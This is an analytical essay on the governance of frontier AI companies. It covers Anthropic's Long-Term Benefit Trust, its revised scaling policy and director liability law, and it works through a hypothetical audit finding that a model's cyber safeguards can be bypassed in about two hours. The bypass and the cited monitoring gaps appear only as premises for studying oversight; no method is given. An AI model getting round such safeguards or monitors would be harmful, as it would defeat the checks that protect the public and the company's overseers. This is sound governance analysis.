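The trust also had trouble keeping its seats filled. Two of the first five trustees left within about seven months of its announcement, and critics complained that it was slow to replace them. In 2024, some of these critics argued that the trust might be powerless, because shareholders might be able to abolish it on terms the public couldn't see. Others replied that its power was limited but real. The trust has since elected several directors, which shows that it has some power. Outsiders haven't seen it use that power against the founders' wishes, so the more important question of whether it can do so remains open.

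Only one of the original trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists the other three serving trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. One of the five seats was empty.

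Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees is mainly known for AI safety research, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. The original five did include a safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The lack of a specialist matters less if the trust mainly has to judge people, since Bernanke and Fontaine have long experience of running institutions. But if trustees had to decide whether directors were ignoring a technical warning, they would depend on advice from the company or from outside evaluators.

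### The case for the design and against it

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before its 2023 crisis and chose a different structure from the start. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. Unlike OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, Anthropic's must consider shareholders' interests, so investors have less reason to fear that the board will suddenly disregard their money.

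Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was important to the company, but she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen there. Israel and Hadfield may both be partly right. The trust can't dismiss Amodei over a weekend, but it can elect directors who dismiss him, and staff and investors could then react as OpenAI's did.

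Anthropic argues that giving the founders so many votes will let them protect its mission from market pressure. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns investors that Anthropic may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, which makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they were not informed.

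There is a good case for this combination if the founders are cautious and outside investors aren't. It also offers some protection if the founders become reckless, because the trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors. The design works less well if the trust is passive or comes to share the founders' view of what is safe. Its directors would then approve whatever the founders wanted, and other shareholders could not object effectively.

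Investors also object to founders holding most of the votes. Shareholders can be an early source of unwelcome information, and founders who can't lose a vote may find it easy to ignore them. Meta, for example, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the issue at annual meetings, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The prospectus acknowledges that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

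Spreading control among seven people helps with this only if they sometimes disagree. They have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, some have known each other for more than a decade, and two are brother and sister. Their unity has probably helped Anthropic, but seven close colleagues who share assumptions may overlook the same danger. The LTBT is more valuable if its trustees don't share those assumptions.

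### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, the same month it announced the trust. The policy committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

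Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That could well be true, and a company that falls behind also loses influence over industry standards and government policy. But the new condition removes the commitment in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

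The new policy did give outsiders more to examine, because it introduced regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed and criticised. Critics of the change can check these reports for errors, but they lost a promise that might have been hard to enforce. Whether that was a good trade depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise even when doing so seriously hurt the company, which it never had to show.

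The trustees don't seem to have said publicly what they advised on the decision. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust when approving changes, so the trust had a right to give its opinion but no veto. Kreps and Hastings, both elected by the trust, were on the board at the time. The trust could have tried to replace them if it strongly objected, but there is no sign that it tried. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have disliked it and decided that it wasn't worth a confrontation. The trust could have clarified its position in a short public statement.

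On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise sounds stronger than the policy, and he made no exception for a close race. But he didn't say how much confidence was necessary or who would decide, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own.

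Anthropic can probably afford a delay of several months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from the listing, while $69.8 billion of its spending commitments fall due within a year. A much longer delay would be harder, because its total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, come to about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly, so its directors will have a strong financial reason to approve the next model, regardless of who elected them.

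## From an audit finding to a decision

Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in seven days. An outside auditor reports that a moderately skilled attacker can get past the model's safeguards against cyberattack requests in about two hours. The company has promised in its published safety framework that safeguards on a model this capable will withstand a week of attack by experts. Management disputes the finding, saying that the auditor tested the model without the account monitoring that will cover real customers, and that this monitoring would catch an attacker in minutes.

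Part of this dispute is factual, since someone can check which version the auditor tested. The rest is a judgement about how much to rely on monitoring, and the managers who make that judgement have a launch date to meet.

### Management and internal audit

The auditor usually reports to the company's staff first. Managers can then fix any flaw the auditor found or postpone the release themselves, but they can also press the auditor to limit the finding to "a configuration not on sale", or keep the report from the board. If the contract required the auditor to send every report to the board and staff at the same time, managers couldn't hide it, and this would cost almost nothing.

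An internal audit function gives directors another source of facts. Its staff work for the company and check whether its controls are effective. Jonas Schuett made the case for one in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), which stresses that internal auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a chief audit executive proposes a plan of audits, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. The audits cover the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's governance, including who can approve or override a release. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks on AI companies covered governance or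 compliance with safety frameworks.

In this case, internal auditors have too little time for a proper review, because even a rapid one takes six to eight weeks. They could still find out within days which version the outside auditor tested and whether the monitoring is switched on. If they had audited the monitoring system earlier in the year, they might already know how quickly it catches attackers.

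Internal auditors can't delay a release, and managers can obstruct them by restricting their access or cutting their budget. The board should therefore set the budget and decide whether to dismiss the chief audit executive. Outsiders may also doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists, which keeps the most sensitive material inside the company. They also warn against letting staff audit controls they recently helped design.

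### The risk committee and the full board

The board's risk committee can question the auditor and the managers separately. It can delay the release if the board has given it that power. Otherwise, it can only make a recommendation. Its chair can suppress the finding until after the launch by leaving it off the agenda.

The independent directors may want to discuss the finding without the chief executive, who is often also a director. A 2026 ruling about Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, suggests they can. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* explains that directors may form a committee that excludes a fellow director if they have a rational basis for doing so.

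The full board can overrule the committee, postpone the release or dismiss the chief executive. In the Market Basket case, the court held that the board acted within its authority when it suspended and dismissed a long-serving chief executive. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) concludes that strong financial results don't protect an executive from dismissal and that a careful process helps the board in court. But the executive in this case didn't control a majority of the votes.

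Directors who have the power to postpone may still decide against it. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the company $100 million and would fix the flaw. Without the delay, there is a 30% chance of an attack that causes $1 billion of damage, of which the company would pay a tenth. On average, the delay would prevent $300 million of damage, but the company would save only $30 million of that, so it would lose money by waiting. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can give weight to the full $300 million, while an ordinary company's directors would need a reason that serves shareholders, such as protecting the company's reputation.

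### Whoever can replace the board

The finding meets the same obstacles up to this point whoever controls the company. The table shows how the four arrangements differ after that.

| Arrangement | Who can delay the release | Who can narrow or suppress the finding | Who can overrule the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with a voting majority | The board, until the founder replaces it | Managers who answer to the founder | The founder |
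| Trust that elects most directors | The board, on the votes of the trust's directors | Managers, if they control what directors see | The trust, by replacing its directors |
| Nonprofit parent | The board, or a safety committee of the parent | Managers, and directors who sit on both boards | The parent |
| Regulator able to restrict the model | The board, or the regulator | Managers, until the regulator demands documents | The regulator, as far as its powers over the model go |

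Suppose the founder's board votes six to one to postpone the launch. Delaware law lets a majority shareholder act by written consent without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. The founder, as majority shareholder, could therefore replace the directors before the launch date. More likely, the directors would foresee this and not vote to postpone.

Courts punish some abuses of control. Business Law Today's *Current Month (August 2026)* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which a controlling founder seized his co-founder's equity after the co-founder asked for independent directors. The court also awarded legal fees, which is unusual. If a founder removed a director for being too cautious, the director would have a much weaker claim, because directors have no general right to keep their seats.

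Under the trust, four of the seven directors can postpone the release without consulting the trustees. If one of those four sides with management, the release goes ahead unless the trustees replace that director within the week. Trustees with other jobs would struggle to hear of the finding, judge it and find a suitable replacement in that time. They could prepare by keeping a list of candidates and insisting that audit reports go straight to the directors they elect.

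The nonprofit parent can probably act fastest if it has a committee, like OpenAI's, that can halt a release. It doesn't have to replace anyone first, and the company's board can't overrule the committee. But the parent's other directors might try to change the committee's membership, especially if those directors also sit on the company's board and have already voted for the release.

A regulator doesn't need any director's support, but it has to learn of the finding. Even the European Commission, which can restrict or recall a model, would probably need longer than a week to gather evidence and hear the company's reply, so it is more likely to act after the release. Its power could still affect the decision to release, since managers who expect a recall have a reason to wait. No US regulator has a comparable power over frontier models.

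A better auditor would change little at the founder's company, because the founder could still launch the model. At the trust's company, the four independent directors can refuse a release, but they may lack the information to judge it if the auditor reports only to management. Management might show them one slide with the claim that the model "meets our framework," and they might approve the release in good faith. Replacing them wouldn't help, because their successors would get the same information.

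### The directors' duty to oversee risks

Shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings. Under Delaware rules that come from the 1996 Caremark case, directors are liable if they make no real effort to set up a system for learning about major risks, or if they have such a system and consciously fail to act on its warnings. Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith. Many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) notes that these clauses don't cover bad faith.

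In a 2019 case about contaminated ice cream that killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court held that boards must make a good-faith effort to oversee risks critical to the business. The safety risks of a frontier AI company's main model would very likely qualify.

The Boeing case shows how much a board depends on having a source of facts. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) describes the allegations that persuaded the court to let a shareholder suit proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that managers mentioned safety to the board when they chose to, and that employees had no channel for raising concerns with directors. They also alleged that managers had seen warnings that never reached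 the board.

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). The more useful result may have been the new safety committee, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

In January 2024, a panel blew off another Boeing aircraft at about 15,000 feet because workers hadn't replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge, Morgan Zurn, dismissed the case in August 2026. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings from reports to the board. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, treated those reports mainly as evidence that the board was doing its job. A warning counts as a "red flag" only if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and only if it concerns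 misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.

Some of the reports described rule-breaking that had continued for years without much improvement. That wasn't enough to sustain the claim against the board, because managers were working on the problems and the board was following their progress. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) adds that the board had agreed to slow production for safety. In the AI case, directors who discussed the finding, recorded management's answer and approved the release would therefore be fairly safe from liability, even if the auditor turned out to be right.

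Directors would have less legal protection if the release broke the law. Zurn distinguishes business risks, on which courts defer to directors, from legal duties, which directors may not knowingly let the company break. Whether two hours of resistance is good enough is a legal question here as well as a business one, because California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and this company promised a week. An auditor therefore leaves directors less room to disagree by writing "this release would violate section 4 of your framework, which California law requires you to follow" than by writing "the safeguards are weak," which they can weigh as a business risk.

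A 2025 case about Regions Bank supports this reading. According to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues, the bank's directors took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they planned how to replace the revenue. The court let the suit proceed because the delay could show bad faith. Yim and colleagues think the Boeing ruling takes a narrower view of liability than other recent decisions, so directors can't be sure which approach a court would follow.

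These suits rarely reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers over the company's handling of privacy went to trial in July 2025 and then settled. It was perhaps the first such trial involving a public company's director, according to Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. After a trial over the contaminated ice cream ended in March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described proving bad faith as "seemingly insurmountable". As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided such a claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

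Companies increasingly use AI to monitor their own operations. But as Pierluigi Matera points out in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), directors can't consciously ignore a warning that an automated system never produced. He argues that evidence of a faulty monitoring system can itself be a red flag. If he is right, directors should follow up on gaps like those that METR and Redwood staff found in OpenAI's monitoring.

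The duty is most useful before anything goes wrong, because it gives boards a reason to set up safety committees and ask for regular reports. It can't do much in the final week, because courts rule too slowly to help; the second Boeing ruling came 31 months after the accident.

### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

If the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation never considered the people an attack might hurt, those people can't sue to enforce the company's purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can bring such a suit. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

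The ownership threshold for challenging a PBC's decision is much easier to meet at Anthropic than at OpenAI. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a campaign group could afford the roughly 24,100 shares needed, but it would have to own them before the decision was made. OpenAI isn't listed, so a shareholder would need 2%, or about $10 billion of stock at its October 2025 valuation. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own enough, but both gain financially when OpenAI sells more. The two attorneys general can enforce their agreements with OpenAI, but those agreements rest on their authority over the nonprofit, not on the company's status as a PBC.

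Winning a lawsuit against the directors would also be hard. Directors satisfy the duty to balance interests if they are informed, have no personal conflict and make a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. Directors who read the audit report but sided with management would probably meet that standard. Directors who never asked for the report would be easier to challenge, because a plaintiff could use the audit as evidence of what they could have known.

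### Ways round a silent board

If the board does nothing, the auditor, a director or an employee may try to warn someone outside.

| Route | What the law provides for AI companies now | What is only proposed or left to contract |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor publishes | No right to publish before a release | Terms such as METR's with Anthropic |
| The auditor alerts a regulator | No duty to do so | A duty like that of financial auditors |
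| A director resigns in public | Listed companies must disclose a resignation over a disagreement | Similar disclosure by unlisted companies |
| An employee reports | Protection in California and the EU | Specific federal protection in the US |
| Customers or insurers apply pressure | General contract and insurance law | A right to hear of serious audit findings |

METR's embedded team at Anthropic could publish such a finding, but an evaluator in the company's lowest access tier would need permission. Even an auditor free to publish should hesitate to describe an unfixed flaw, because attackers could use the description. The auditor could instead announce that it had advised against the release and that the company was going ahead.

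Financial auditors have a stronger tool. Since 1995, US law has required an auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company to tell the board if management hasn't dealt with it. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the auditor doesn't receive proof that the board has done so, the auditor must send its own report to the Commission within another business day.

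AI auditors have no such duty. The redacted report that Illinois will require from 2028 could reach the state three weeks after this model's release. A rule based on the financial one would fit the case much better. The main objection is that companies would show auditors less if every serious finding might reach a regulator. This is a strong objection while access is voluntary, because a company can stop inviting evaluators, but it is weaker where the law requires an audit and entitles the auditor to see the evidence.

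A director can resign in protest. If a director of a listed US company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company must disclose this within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote about it. This could make a private dispute public before the launch. But the resignation also removes a cautious vote from the board. If one of the trust's four directors resigned, the remaining six directors could split evenly.

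Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred AI developers from punishing staff who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. An engineer in this case could report that the company was about to break its own framework. The protection doesn't cover reports to journalists, or employees whose jobs don't involve those risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to directors at least once a quarter. That would fill one of the gaps at Boeing before the crashes, but a quarterly report could easily reach directors after the launch.

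The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect contractors as well as employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would create federal protection specifically for AI whistleblowers. For now, federal law protects staff at listed US companies who report securities fraud, but this helps only if the company has also misled investors about the danger.

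Customers and insurers can't respond to a finding they haven't heard about. A bank could require its AI supplier, by contract, to disclose any serious audit finding that is still unresolved at release, and could refuse to install the model until the problem is fixed. An insurer can ask about such findings when an AI company buys or renews a policy. If the company conceals one, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim, so managers who hide the auditor's report from their directors might also put the company's insurance at risk.
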